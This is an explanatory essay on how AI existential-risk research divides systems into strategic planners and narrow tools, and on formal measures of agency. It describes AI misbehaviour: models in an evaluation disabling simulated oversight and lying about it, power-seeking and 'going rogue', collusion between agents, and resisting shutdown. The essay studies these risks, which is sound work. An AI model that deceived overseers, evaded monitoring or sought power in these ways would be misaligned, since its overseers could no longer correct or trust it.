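# Strategic planners and narrow tools: how existential risk analyses classify future AI systems

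## The two categories and the properties behind them

Analysts of existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether future AI systems could cause human extinction or some comparably permanent loss, and by what steps. To answer, they first have to say what kind of system they are worried about. For a program that designs proteins on request, they will want to know who sends the requests. For a program that runs a company, controls its bank accounts and plans years ahead, they will also want to know what objectives it pursues and whether anyone could still switch it off.

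Two kinds of system recur in this literature. Strategic planners are broadly informed systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, and that make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. Narrow tools perform at or above expert level in one bounded domain, while people set their goals and decide how to use them. The division is useful but rough, because it sorts systems by both the breadth of their abilities and whether they pursue goals, and these two properties do not have to go together.

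### Existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity or the permanent destruction of its long-term potential. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, takes the core of this definition from the philosopher Toby Ord. Besides extinction, the case that matters for AI is permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose any real say over the future. Whether disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe is partly a value judgment, and Carlsmith makes it a separate premise, the last of six. A reader can therefore accept that AI systems might permanently disempower humanity and still dispute that this would be an existential catastrophe.

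The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than humanity. Read literally, it leaves room to argue that human extinction would not be an existential catastrophe if a flourishing civilisation of machines remained. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes Bostrom's definition but focuses on humanity, partly because most of the scholarly and public debate does.

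A cyberattack that blacked out a continent for a month would be a disaster, but it would fall far short of the permanence requirement. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a grading scheme by Stix and colleagues that also rates severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) separately from persistence (how hard the consequences are to interrupt). Only scenarios that score high on both count as strict loss of control.

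### Misuse, accident and misalignment

How a harm comes about is separate from how severe it is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), gives examples of the usual ways AI systems cause harm. In misuse, a person intends the harm, as when a hacker gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. In an accident, which the paper calls a mistake, nobody intends the harm and the system lacks the information that would have prevented it. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might have no record that a transmission line needs maintenance, overload the line and burn it out. In misalignment, the harm comes from the system's objectives. Such a system might give its overseers confident answers that survive their scrutiny but are wrong according to its own internal knowledge.

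Carlsmith distinguishes accidents from misalignment by asking whether a system's unwanted behaviour comes from a lack of competence or from its objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price was still trying to make money, so it failed through a lack of competence. Misaligned behaviour is competent but unwanted. He compares it to an employee stealing from the company, and a failure of competence to an employee giving a bad presentation. He concedes that he has no rigorous method for deciding when objectives are to blame.

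Analysts keep the labels because the remedies differ. A developer counters misuse by restricting access and guarding the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. To address misalignment, the developer tries to train better objectives and, in case that fails, treats the system as an untrusted insider. Shah and colleagues leave accidents out of their plan, arguing that testing and other ordinary safety engineering have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work about as well for AI. That may be too hopeful for systems that do things no human organisation has done before. The plan also leaves out structural risks, which are harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems and that changing any one of them would not have prevented.

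Shah and colleagues decline to call their list a categorisation because real cases mix the routes. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to smuggle out its weights. The remedies can also conflict. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean generally intelligent AI agents, poses catastrophic risks. They argue that aligned AGI also creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, since a system that reliably does what people want will do so for people who want terrible things. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly make that misuse more likely.

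On Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument, strategic planners raise the problem of misuse as well as misalignment, because they can fall into the wrong hands. Narrow tools fit more neatly under misuse. According to the "catastrophic tools" argument in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, AI speeds up the development of dangerous non-AI technologies and puts them within reach of more people. This argument applies even if the AI systems have no objectives.

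### Generality and agency

Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can perform or learn, regardless of how well it does any one of them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. There are four combinations of these properties, since a system can be general, pursue goals, do both or do neither.

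| | Pursues goals | Does not pursue goals |
|---|---|---|
| **General** | Strategic planner | Broadly knowledgeable system that only predicts or explains |
| **Narrow** | Game-playing program that plans its moves | Narrow tool, such as a program that classifies proteins |

The two-way division covers only the top-left and bottom-right cells. Carlsmith's examples belong in the bottom-left cell. His definition of a planner includes DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo and also MuZero, which learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves. He would also include various self-driving cars. But AlphaGo models only the Go board, so its plans cannot include gaining power over people. The top-right cell holds the kind of system that Bengio and colleagues want to build, which would explain events and assign them probabilities without pursuing goals in the world.

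People conflate the two properties partly because humans have both. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI research has taken human cognition as its model for decades, and has therefore pursued intelligence and agency together. Carlsmith is wary of reasoning from the human case. People have often claimed that an AI system will need some ability for a task because humans use it, and his impression is that such claims have a poor track record. For example, the self-driving cars of 2021 had little big-picture understanding of what was going on, though driving might have seemed to require it.

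Forecasters also have reason to separate the properties. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a system might excel in enough cognitive domains to meet an economic definition of AGI and still not pursue goals autonomously. It also warns that dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biological research or persuasion could arrive before AGI by any definition. Analysts who don't worry about those abilities until a strategic planner appears may therefore be too late.

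Agency and breadth both vary by degree, which yes-or-no answers hide. Bengio and colleagues say agency depends on a system's goal-directedness, intelligence and affordances (the range of actions open to it). Their example of zero affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent but cannot act on the world. A developer can therefore make a system less dangerous without removing its goals, for instance by restricting its actions or shortening its planning horizon. Breadth is also uneven, with AI systems superhuman at Go but weak at other things. Bengio and colleagues expect risk to rise steadily as particular abilities improve, perhaps with no definite moment at which AGI arrives. Carlsmith also objects that the usual contrast between AGI and narrow AI blurs the difference between the tasks a system can perform now and the tasks it could learn.

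### Ability, tendency and deployment

A system's place in the table does not settle what it will do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review that came out in February 2026, considers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It lists three conditions for them:

- **Ability.** The system can do things that would undermine human control, such as hiding its behaviour from monitors or carrying out long plans in spite of obstacles.
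- **Tendency.** It actually uses those abilities in harmful ways. The technical word is propensity, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) explains as how often, and why, AI systems use abilities that undermine control.
- **Deployment.** People have put it in a setting where it has, or can gain, the access and opportunity to cause harm.

A scenario needs all three. A system that could disable its monitors but never does poses no such threat, and neither does one that regularly tries to from inside a test environment it cannot leave.

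Evidence for one condition is easily mistaken for evidence of another, as an experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows. Researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and made false statements about their actions when the researchers confronted them. This is fair evidence of ability at a simple level, but weaker evidence of tendency, because the instruction pushed the models towards ruthless methods. It shows almost nothing about deployment, since the oversight was simulated.

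Uuk and colleagues found a similar gap across 19 empirical studies of eight properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They judged that the studies together make loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. None of the studies achieved high external validity, meaning that none gave strong grounds for expecting the same result in real use. Uuk and colleagues add that responsible researchers may never be able to achieve it for the most dangerous properties. This is presumably because a fully realistic test of whether a system would escape must give it a real chance to escape. The review also covers only systems from mid-2025 or earlier, so it is a poor guide to the abilities of newer ones.

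Experts disagree about loss of control along the same lines. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts think that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. Others think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Two people who agree about what a future system will be able to do can still give very different estimates of the risk, because they expect the system to have different tendencies or to be deployed differently.

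The three conditions come from work on loss of control, but they also apply to narrow tools with one change. A tool has no goals, so in a case of misuse the harmful tendency belongs to a person or an organisation. The deployment condition then covers who can get hold of the tool and what else they would need. For example, a program that designs toxic molecules has the same abilities on a secure network with a few vetted chemists as on a public website, but the risk is quite different. Conditions about access, permissions, oversight, operators or incentives are deployment assumptions. A risk scenario needs them in addition to the system's abilities, but authors often leave them unstated.

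### How the categories developed

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, contrasted tools with agents in 2011–2012 while criticising the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions. Both kinds of system first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the data D. A tool then summarises the calculation for a user, including the likely intermediate effects of A and other actions that would score well, whereas an agent executes A. These definitions don't require a tool to be narrow. Armstrong went on to discuss a superintelligent tool, which would belong in the top-right cell of the table, while one of his commenters suspected that Karnofsky had something much less general in mind. Later uses of "tool" often leave it unclear whether the system is meant to be narrow.

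In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described four types of system. An oracle only answers questions, according to the reading guide *Superintelligence 15*. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on an open-ended mandate without further commands. A tool is software that its makers did not design as an agent, though Bostrom doubted that a very powerful one would remain harmless. *Superintelligence 16*, the guide's next instalment, interprets his reason as being that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal. Oracles, genies and sovereigns differ largely in how much their operators let them do, which is a matter of deployment. An oracle could still plan, and Carlsmith allows that a system that can only answer questions may count as an agent.

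Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that a large collection of specialised AI services could do the work that others expected of a single general agent. In his 2021 report, Carlsmith replaced the single notion of a dangerous agent with three requirements: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. He calls a system that meets all three an APS system, and "strategic planner" is a plainer name for it.

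## What a system needs to belong to each category

Carlsmith chose his three conditions to fit the particular worry that AI systems with the wrong objectives will try to gain power over people, because power is useful for almost any objective. He points out that a melted-down nuclear plant is dangerous and hard to clean up, but does not try to stop the cleanup. His conditions describe a system that might resist such efforts, and could be good enough at it to matter.

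### Advanced capability

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world. Carlsmith lists scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. The system has to automate the task more or less completely, but it may consist of many smaller systems working together. This condition limits the argument to systems whose attempts to gain power would be worth taking seriously, which excludes a chatbot that schemes against its owner but is bad at everything else.

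The words "in today's world" matter because the power a skill gives depends on what everyone else can do. Superhuman hacking gives an attacker a lot of power while people defend most networks by hand, but less once the defenders have AI systems as good as the attacker's.

Carlsmith sets a low bar that does not require human-level AI, AGI or superintelligence, because one superhuman skill can be enough for serious harm. For example, a system that excelled only at breaking into computers and copying itself could still spread very widely. He aims for a necessary condition for danger rather than a sufficient one, so some systems that meet it might not be very threatening, even in large numbers. He prefers a stricter and more precise threshold, at which machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, but he thinks the danger could arrive before then. He doubts that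 any threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

Carlsmith sets a low bar for counting as a strategic planner, which affects how to read his forecasts. In 2021 he put the chance that strategic planners would be possible and affordable to build by 2070 at about 65%. The chance of systems that could overpower humanity should be lower, and most of his six-premise argument is about what would have to happen between the first stage and the second.

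### Agentic planning

Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world. One of Carlsmith's standard examples is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The traveller uses a model to predict the outcomes of different actions, and chooses actions whose outcomes score well by some set of criteria. The case for expecting power-seeking depends on this condition. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help to achieve objectives, but their usefulness only affects the behaviour of a system that chooses actions for their results.

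Carlsmith counts a system as planning if its workings are close enough to planning that people can predict its behaviour by assuming that it plans. He sets no other rules about what has to happen inside it. A forest fire does not qualify because, although it tends towards the same result from many starting points, nothing in the fire represents that result in advance. Thermostats and balls rolling downhill fail for the same reason. Carlsmith likes to emphasise planning partly because people readily say that a thermostat is "trying" to keep the house warm, but are less tempted to say that it is planning to.

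Many disputes about AI risk concern features that he leaves out of the definition. An agentic planner does not need:

- to maximise expected utility, as an ideal agent in decision theory does. Bengio and colleagues agree, on the grounds that real agents can only do this approximately.
- an explicit objective function, which is a formula inside the system for how good each outcome is. People plan holidays without one.
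- long-term goals, or goals that stay the same in all circumstances. A system may start planning only when someone gives it a task, and have no objectives between tasks.
- the ability to modify itself, or to go on learning while in use.
- the power to do anything except answer questions. Even a system in an isolated test environment, Bengio and colleagues note, has some influence through the people who operate it.

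Nor does the system have to plan all the time, or in a way that observers can easily detect.

These exclusions make the category wide. Showing that language models do not maximise expected utility, for instance, does not rule out that they are strategic planners. But a wide category is easy to misuse. Carlsmith says that muddy concepts of agency are one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead, since people may use a weak concept at one step and a stronger one at the next. Someone could show that a language model works out the end of a sentence before writing the beginning, and then reason as though the model would pursue an objective for months.

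### Why writing a plan is not enough

A language model may write an excellent business plan on request, but Carlsmith does not count this as agentic planning, because the objectives in the plan belong to the company it describes. The classification depends on why the model produced those words. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, learned to predict human-written text, so it might produce a business plan because one is likely to follow such a request. An agentic planner would produce it because it predicted that those words would bring about something it was aiming for.

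A planner and a pure text predictor would behave differently if circumstances changed. Suppose the system learns that its reader never gets past the first page. A planner that aimed at the company's success would move the crucial advice to page one. A pure text predictor would do so only if documents of that kind usually put it there. A planner that aimed at something else, such as a bigger computing budget for itself, might deliberately recommend a worse strategy.

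It can be hard to tell from a system's behavior which category it belongs to. Carlsmith says that a system like GPT-3 might do something like agentic planning to generate its output, and that the output would not necessarily reveal it. He is also unsure about AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft. It carries out complex strategies over long periods, but perhaps without representing the long-term consequences of its actions.

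### Strategic awareness

A planner has strategic awareness if the model it plans with is broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment. Carlsmith suggests that such a system could say, about as well as humans can, what would happen if it had more computing power and what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo could not, because it models only the Go board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars also lack strategic awareness, though he says he has not investigated them. As he understood it in 2021, they combined route planning on a fairly crude map with short-term predictions about traffic.

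Answering questions about its situation well is not enough, because a system must also use this knowledge when it makes plans. Whether it does so is hard to judge in language models. Developers train them on huge amounts of internet text, and Carlsmith thinks this makes it hard to keep them ignorant of their strategic situation. A language model may therefore know all about servers, passwords and off switches without this affecting what it does, just as an accountant can know how embezzlement works and never think of it while doing the books.

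### What else a system needs before it seeks power

A system can meet all three conditions and never seek power, for example because its objectives don't extend beyond a five-minute job. Carlsmith came to think his 2021 report had been too vague about how the usefulness of power would lead a system to seek it. He gave a more detailed list of prerequisites in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), which focuses on attempts to take over the world. In February 2025 he revised the list to cover any attempt to gain or keep power in problematic ways that people did not intend, which he calls "going rogue".

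The agency prerequisites concern how the system decides what to do. It must be capable of agentic planning, and that planning must drive its behaviour in the case at hand. It must also stick to its plans well enough to carry them out, unlike a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't. Its search for plans must include some that involve going rogue. A system might leave these out because it would have rejected them anyway, just as someone fetching coffee doesn't consider taking over the world to make sure of getting it. It might also overlook a rogue plan that it would have chosen. Carlsmith is more worried about relying on this kind of oversight, because people's safety would then depend on a superintelligent system continuing to make mistakes.

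To meet the motivation prerequisites, a system must have at least some motivation directed at outcomes in the world. Its time horizon must also be long enough for it to gain power and then use that power to promote those outcomes. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help.

These prerequisites bring back some of what the 2021 definition left out. A system with only short-term goals can still be a strategic planner, but it has less reason to seek power. Carlsmith made this point in 2021 but warned that an extremely capable system might do a lot of harm in a short time. The category therefore includes systems he would not expect to try to take over.

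The incentive prerequisites concern whether the system would prefer going rogue to its other options. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has about a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would then have to move abroad and live under a false identity. Her decision depends on how satisfied she is with her life, how much she wants the money on those terms, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. Carlsmith analyses an AI system's choice in the same way. Developers can try to change the system's motivations or its options, and he expects them to need both.

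#### Which prerequisites to expect by default

Carlsmith expects future AI agents to meet the agency and motivation prerequisites, or something close to them, by default. A system that can run a company or complete a week-long coding project has to plan, follow through and aim at results, and AI companies are trying to build such systems. In February 2025 he thought existing AI agents already did these things, at least in weak forms. He was less sure whether they considered rogue plans or had a long enough time horizon.

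The time horizon is the weakest part of this forecast. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial argument for systems that optimise over an unlimited future, and he thinks many useful tasks are too short to encourage large-scale power-seeking. Other tasks, such as managing a retirement portfolio or helping a company to grow for five years, need a longer time horizon. Developers could also create a long time horizon by accident. If they trained a system to avoid harm, for example, it might learn to avoid harm in the distant future too. Carlsmith also thinks people could probably get a lot of useful intellectual work from systems that lack some of these prerequisites.

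He is much less sure about the incentives, even for superintelligent agents. The classic argument for AI risk simplifies them by assuming that the system could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. It would not have to worry about failing, and if it had an inhibition against lying, it could probably find a route that didn't involve lying. Even a slight preference for more power could then be decisive. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* cites Bostrom's example of an AI system that has to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has succeeded. This only makes sense if takeover has almost no downside. Even a 1% chance that the attempt would get the system shut down and the paperclip destroyed would make takeover much less attractive.

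Commenters on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* disagreed about how an AI system would weigh these drawbacks. One expected it to put almost no value on the best peaceful option, because its values would hardly overlap with human ones. Another argued that it could buy a huge number of paperclips by selling its services lawfully, without fighting a war that it might lose. A third replied that takeover could be lawful and peaceful too, for instance if AI systems spread an ideology that led people to submit to them. These are guesses, since none of the commenters had data on the motives of such systems, but they address particular benefits and drawbacks and so are more specific than the claim that power is useful.

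### What makes a system a narrow tool

A narrow tool must perform at expert level, work within a bounded domain, have no objectives of its own, and rely on people to supply the goals, judgement and materials.

Expert performance is the easiest condition to check. Bengio and colleagues mention programs that predict protein structures, play chess or detect cancer in medical images, and note that such programs can beat powerful general systems in their own fields. Unlike advanced capability, expert performance does not have to confer power. For example, the world's best program for identifying birdsong may be no use to someone who wants to overthrow a government.

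Carlsmith distinguishes what a system can do now from what it could learn, which makes it harder to say whether its domain is bounded. MuZero can learn chess, Go, shogi or Atari games, but a copy that has learned only Go cannot play chess, so its performance is narrower than its ability to learn. Carlsmith describes how GPT-3's developers trained it to a fairly general level and later fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on specific tasks such as coding. A company could sell such a system as a coding assistant even though it retained broad knowledge of other subjects. Analysts therefore need to test what a system can do outside its advertised job, and ask how easily somebody could teach it more, before deciding whether it is narrow. For example, if a developer publishes a protein model's weights, someone else may extend its abilities.

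A narrow tool must also have no objectives of its own. Developers usually train such programs by adjusting them until they score well on some measure, but the finished program need not pursue a high score. Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another. By this standard, a chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, but a classifier that learns only to estimate the probability of each label has none.

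They add that a classifier does have a preference if it artificially gives one label twice as much weight as another. Engineers might well weight a cancer detector this way, since missing a tumour is usually worse than raising a false alarm, but it would be strange to treat the detector as an agent on that basis. Carlsmith's planning condition is more sensible because it excludes the detector, which favours one label but makes no plans to bring anything about.

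The remaining condition is that people do everything else. They decide which protein is worth designing, judge which of the program's suggestions to trust, buy the materials and run the experiments. This condition depends on how the program is used, so it can stop being true even if the program stays the same. An engineer might connect the protein program to a robotic laboratory and other software that chooses each new target. The program would still be narrow, but the combined system might plan and act with little human involvement.

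The source of a system's goal is not enough to classify it, because a strategic planner can get its objective from a user, just as a tool can. The planner then chooses its own means, perhaps over many steps, and may adopt subgoals that the user never mentioned, whereas the tool produces an output and leaves the next decision to a person.

### Narrow systems that do pursue goals

Bengio and colleagues use the term narrow agentic AIs for systems that pursue goals in a bounded domain, such as self-driving cars. They argue that these systems might be safe to operate if their abilities are limited enough. Escaping human control would require general knowledge that a program specialising in chess or protein structures is unlikely to have.

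Bengio and colleagues suggest using a safe, general, non-agentic system to generate data for training a new system in a single field. Developers would choose a field that does not make the new system an expert in hacking or persuasion. They argue that the new system could be superhuman in its field and still be unable to escape human control by itself.

Several narrow agents with complementary skills might collude if working together at people's expense made their goals easier to achieve. For instance, an agent that could find security holes might work with another that was good at deceiving employees. Bengio and colleagues say that such collusion could result from each agent capably pursuing its own objectives, even if nobody programmed them to collude. They also warn that a narrow agent might find a way to create more capable versions of itself.

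They report no experiments in which narrow agents do either of these things, and the danger surely depends on the domain. A chess program cannot collude, because it represents nothing beyond the board. An agent that trades with other agents already models their behaviour and can communicate with them. The more a narrow agent's job involves computers or other agents, the weaker the argument that its ignorance makes it safe.

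That argument also relies on the system having narrow knowledge, which is different from having narrow skills. Carlsmith considers specialised strategic planners, which are outstanding in one area but understand their wider situation. He thinks a planner skilled at a particular kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy, would be much less dangerous than a general one and about as useful for curing cancer. But it would still understand what it meant for people to turn it off, and a system skilled in science could design a new virus, so calling it "narrow" does not imply that it is as harmless as AlphaGo.

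### Five systems compared

The table applies these conditions to five systems. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, plays chess, shogi and Go. The protein-design model proposes new proteins to a user's specification. The chatbot can only answer questions. The final column covers a current frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) running as an agent. Surrounding software, called a scaffold, feeds it information, lets it call other programs and carries out its outputs.

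A question mark means that the answer in a cell is uncertain, and any word before it is the more likely answer. A dash means that the question does not apply because the system does not plan.

| Condition | Thermostat | AlphaZero | Protein-design model | Chatbot that only answers | Frontier model as agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **For a strategic planner** | | | | | |
| Advanced capability | No | No | No? | Yes? | Yes? |
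| Agentic planning | No | Yes | No? | ? | Yes |
| Strategic awareness | No | No | No | ? | Yes? |
| **Further prerequisites for seeking power** | | | | | |
| Planning drives its behaviour | – | Yes | – | ? | Yes |
| Carries its plans through | – | Yes | – | ? | Yes |
| Considers rogue plans | – | No | – | ? | ? |
| Aims at outcomes in the world | – | No? | – | ? | Yes |
| Long enough time horizon | – | No | – | ? | ? |
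| Incentives favour going rogue | – | No | – | ? | ? |
| **For a narrow tool** | | | | | |
| Expert level or better | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes? |
| Bounded domain | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| No objectives of its own | Yes | No | Yes? | ? | No |
| People supply goals, judgement and materials | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes | In part |
| **Category** | Trivial narrow tool | Narrow agent | Narrow tool | Unclear | Strategic planner? |

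The thermostat is a narrow tool only on a literal reading of the definition, though its classification matters little. It probably holds a room at 20 degrees more steadily than a person switching the heating on and off by hand, but this job has no experts to compare it with.

The only doubtful cell for AlphaZero is the one about outcomes in the world. AlphaZero plans in order to win, and a win is an outcome of a sort, but it exists only within the game. Its plans therefore don't involve money or extra computers, and they extend no further than the last move.

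The protein-design model may be superhuman at one step in scientific research, but Carlsmith's capability condition requires a system to automate the task more or less completely. The model's "no" for planning is less certain than the thermostat's. Some design programs generate a candidate directly, much as a language model generates text, but others search through many candidates for the one with the best score, which resembles AlphaZero searching for a move. Because this search compares molecules rather than the consequences of the program's own actions, "no" still seems the better answer.

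#### The chatbot

The chatbot is the hardest system to classify because it cannot carry out a cyberattack if it can only talk, but it can still persuade people. Bengio and colleagues cite evaluations in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was at least as persuasive as humans. These results do not show that it could beat the best human persuaders, though later models are more capable.

They also say that a language model has no goals if developers only train it to model human text, but that further training to follow instructions and earn good ratings from people typically gives it some. A chatbot can prefer certain answers without planning. If it chooses its words for their effect on the reader, using a broad model of the world, it may be a strategic planner even though it can act only through conversation. If it does not, it belongs with the general systems that pursue no goals. The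 other question marks in its column depend on which of these is true.

A system with more complex goals is not necessarily better at planning. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 higher for goal complexity than AlphaGo, because the chatbot can respond sensibly to a range of complicated requests while AlphaGo mainly pursues a single goal. But by Carlsmith's test, only AlphaGo clearly plans. The paper also gives equal grades for goal complexity to a Waymo self-driving car and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, when the model can use tools. The car has to plan routes, avoid obstacles and obey traffic rules, which is complicated but requires no knowledge of power.

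#### The frontier model as agent

The frontier model and chatbot columns may describe the same underlying model. They differ because the frontier model has a scaffold that lets it carry out a series of actions and respond to the results. The table's firm answers on planning, follow-through and aiming at outcomes rely on Carlsmith's 2025 judgement that existing agents met these conditions at least weakly.

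Evidence about advanced capability goes out of date quickly. In early 2025, Bengio and colleagues cited tests in which Anthropic's Claude matched or beat good human programmers on software engineering tasks that took a few hours, though humans did better on longer ones. Models have improved a great deal since, so they probably now have advanced capability. The remaining doubt is whether they outperform the best people at whole tasks, such as running a research programme or a political campaign, or only at the parts that are easy to test.

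The incentive cell has no single answer because incentives depend on the deployment. An agent that fixes software may have no rogue option with a realistic chance of success while it is closely monitored, but it might have several if it has administrator access and nobody is watching.

Strategic awareness is the most disputed requirement. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that nobody has observed autonomous strategic awareness in AI systems, and that current generative models remain narrow. Its evidence ends in 2025. Its use of "narrow" is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a narrow system works within a bounded domain, since these models can discuss tax law, write software and translate poetry.

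The claim about awareness deserves more weight. The models that disabled simulated oversight in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had been told to be ruthless, so their behavior is not evidence that models would act on their knowledge of power without that instruction. But a system meets Carlsmith's condition for strategic awareness if it uses an accurate model of power in its planning, even if a person gave it both the objective and the instruction to be ruthless.

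## How researchers measure goal pursuit and breadth of ability

Most of the question marks in the table of five systems concern planning and goals. Researchers have tried to replace such guesses with formal tests, which often start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". On this view, an observer can reasonably say that a system has beliefs and goals if this helps to predict what it will do, which suggests testing behaviour. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are real states inside a system that cause its actions, which suggests looking inside the model. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) argues for looking inside, because language models learn to imitate people and may write as if they had goals whether or not they do.

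### Agents and devices

One could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but this would not explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws predict its path more easily. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this kind of comparison into a calculation. Their observer considers two explanations of a system's behaviour. Either it is a device, which follows some rule for turning inputs into outputs, or it is an agent, which chooses actions that serve some goal. The observer treats the two as equally likely at first, calculates how probable each would make the behaviour, and updates with Bayes' rule:

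$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent}) + P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{device})}$$

Each explanation covers many possibilities, so the observer averages over the rules a device might follow and the goals an agent might have.

Orseau and colleagues tested this method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They defined a device as something that could respond only to its last move and the square in front of it, while an agent could only aim for one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured an agent by roughly 940 to 1. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, they favoured a device by more than 200 million to 1. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still classified as an agent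 because the balloon was so hard to reach. Random movement fitted both explanations badly, but the method gave "device" a probability of 92%.

Whether a system is classified as an agent or a device depends on which explanations the observer considers. In one trial, the triangle headed for one balloon, then switched to another. It looked like a device if the observer assumed that agents never change their goals, but was almost certainly an agent if the observer allowed for occasional changes. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition of agency relative.

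Their method can also count a system that only reacts as an agent. AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the program that suggests moves, plays Go at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of numbers, so "it wants to win" is a much simpler account. It is less clear whether the network meets Carlsmith's planning condition, since it may have learned which moves tend to win without representing their consequences.

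### Would the system adapt?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would change their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water very well, but it is not an agent by this definition because it would not adjust if the pipe were wider. They object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does, and so might mistake the rock for an agent.

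In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left, but the floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. Going right therefore gives it a 70% chance of getting the cheese, and going left gives it 30%. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped to the opposite side 75% of the time, a mouse that wanted cheese and knew about the change would start going left, while one that went right out of habit would keep going right.

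To use the test, a researcher changes one causal link at a time, gives the system a chance to learn about the change, and records which parts of its behaviour adapt. The chance to learn is essential because a system without information about a change has no reason to respond to it. Kenton and colleagues give algorithms that use these data to identify which variables are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve.

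Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, an existing thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. Similarly, for most systems that learn by trial and error, they say the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally is not, because it has stopped learning. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

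Language models complicate this test because they may pass it without any change to their weights. A user can tell a model in plain words that an action now has a different effect, and the model may change its plan accordingly. Researchers could in principle apply the same test to power-seeking. If an AI agent kept collecting computing power after learning that the extra power no longer helped with its task, either it had some further use for the power or it was acting out of habit.

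### A score for goal-directedness

The causal test sorts systems into agents and non-agents. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming the system pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

The observer first needs to know how a system with that goal would behave. It would be too strict to assume that it always chooses the best action, since a clumsy agent still has goals. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that a system could achieve. For each level, they take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible (having maximum entropy), which avoids building in any other assumptions. The score uses whichever of these policies best predicts the real system:

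$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{*}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D} \left(\ln \pi^{*}(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \ln \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

Here U is the utility function, which scores how well each outcome serves the goal. The system's actual policy is π, and π* is any of the maximum entropy policies. D is a decision, Pa<sub>D</sub> is the information available when the system makes it, and n<sub>D</sub> is the number of options. E<sub>π</sub> is an average over what the system actually does.

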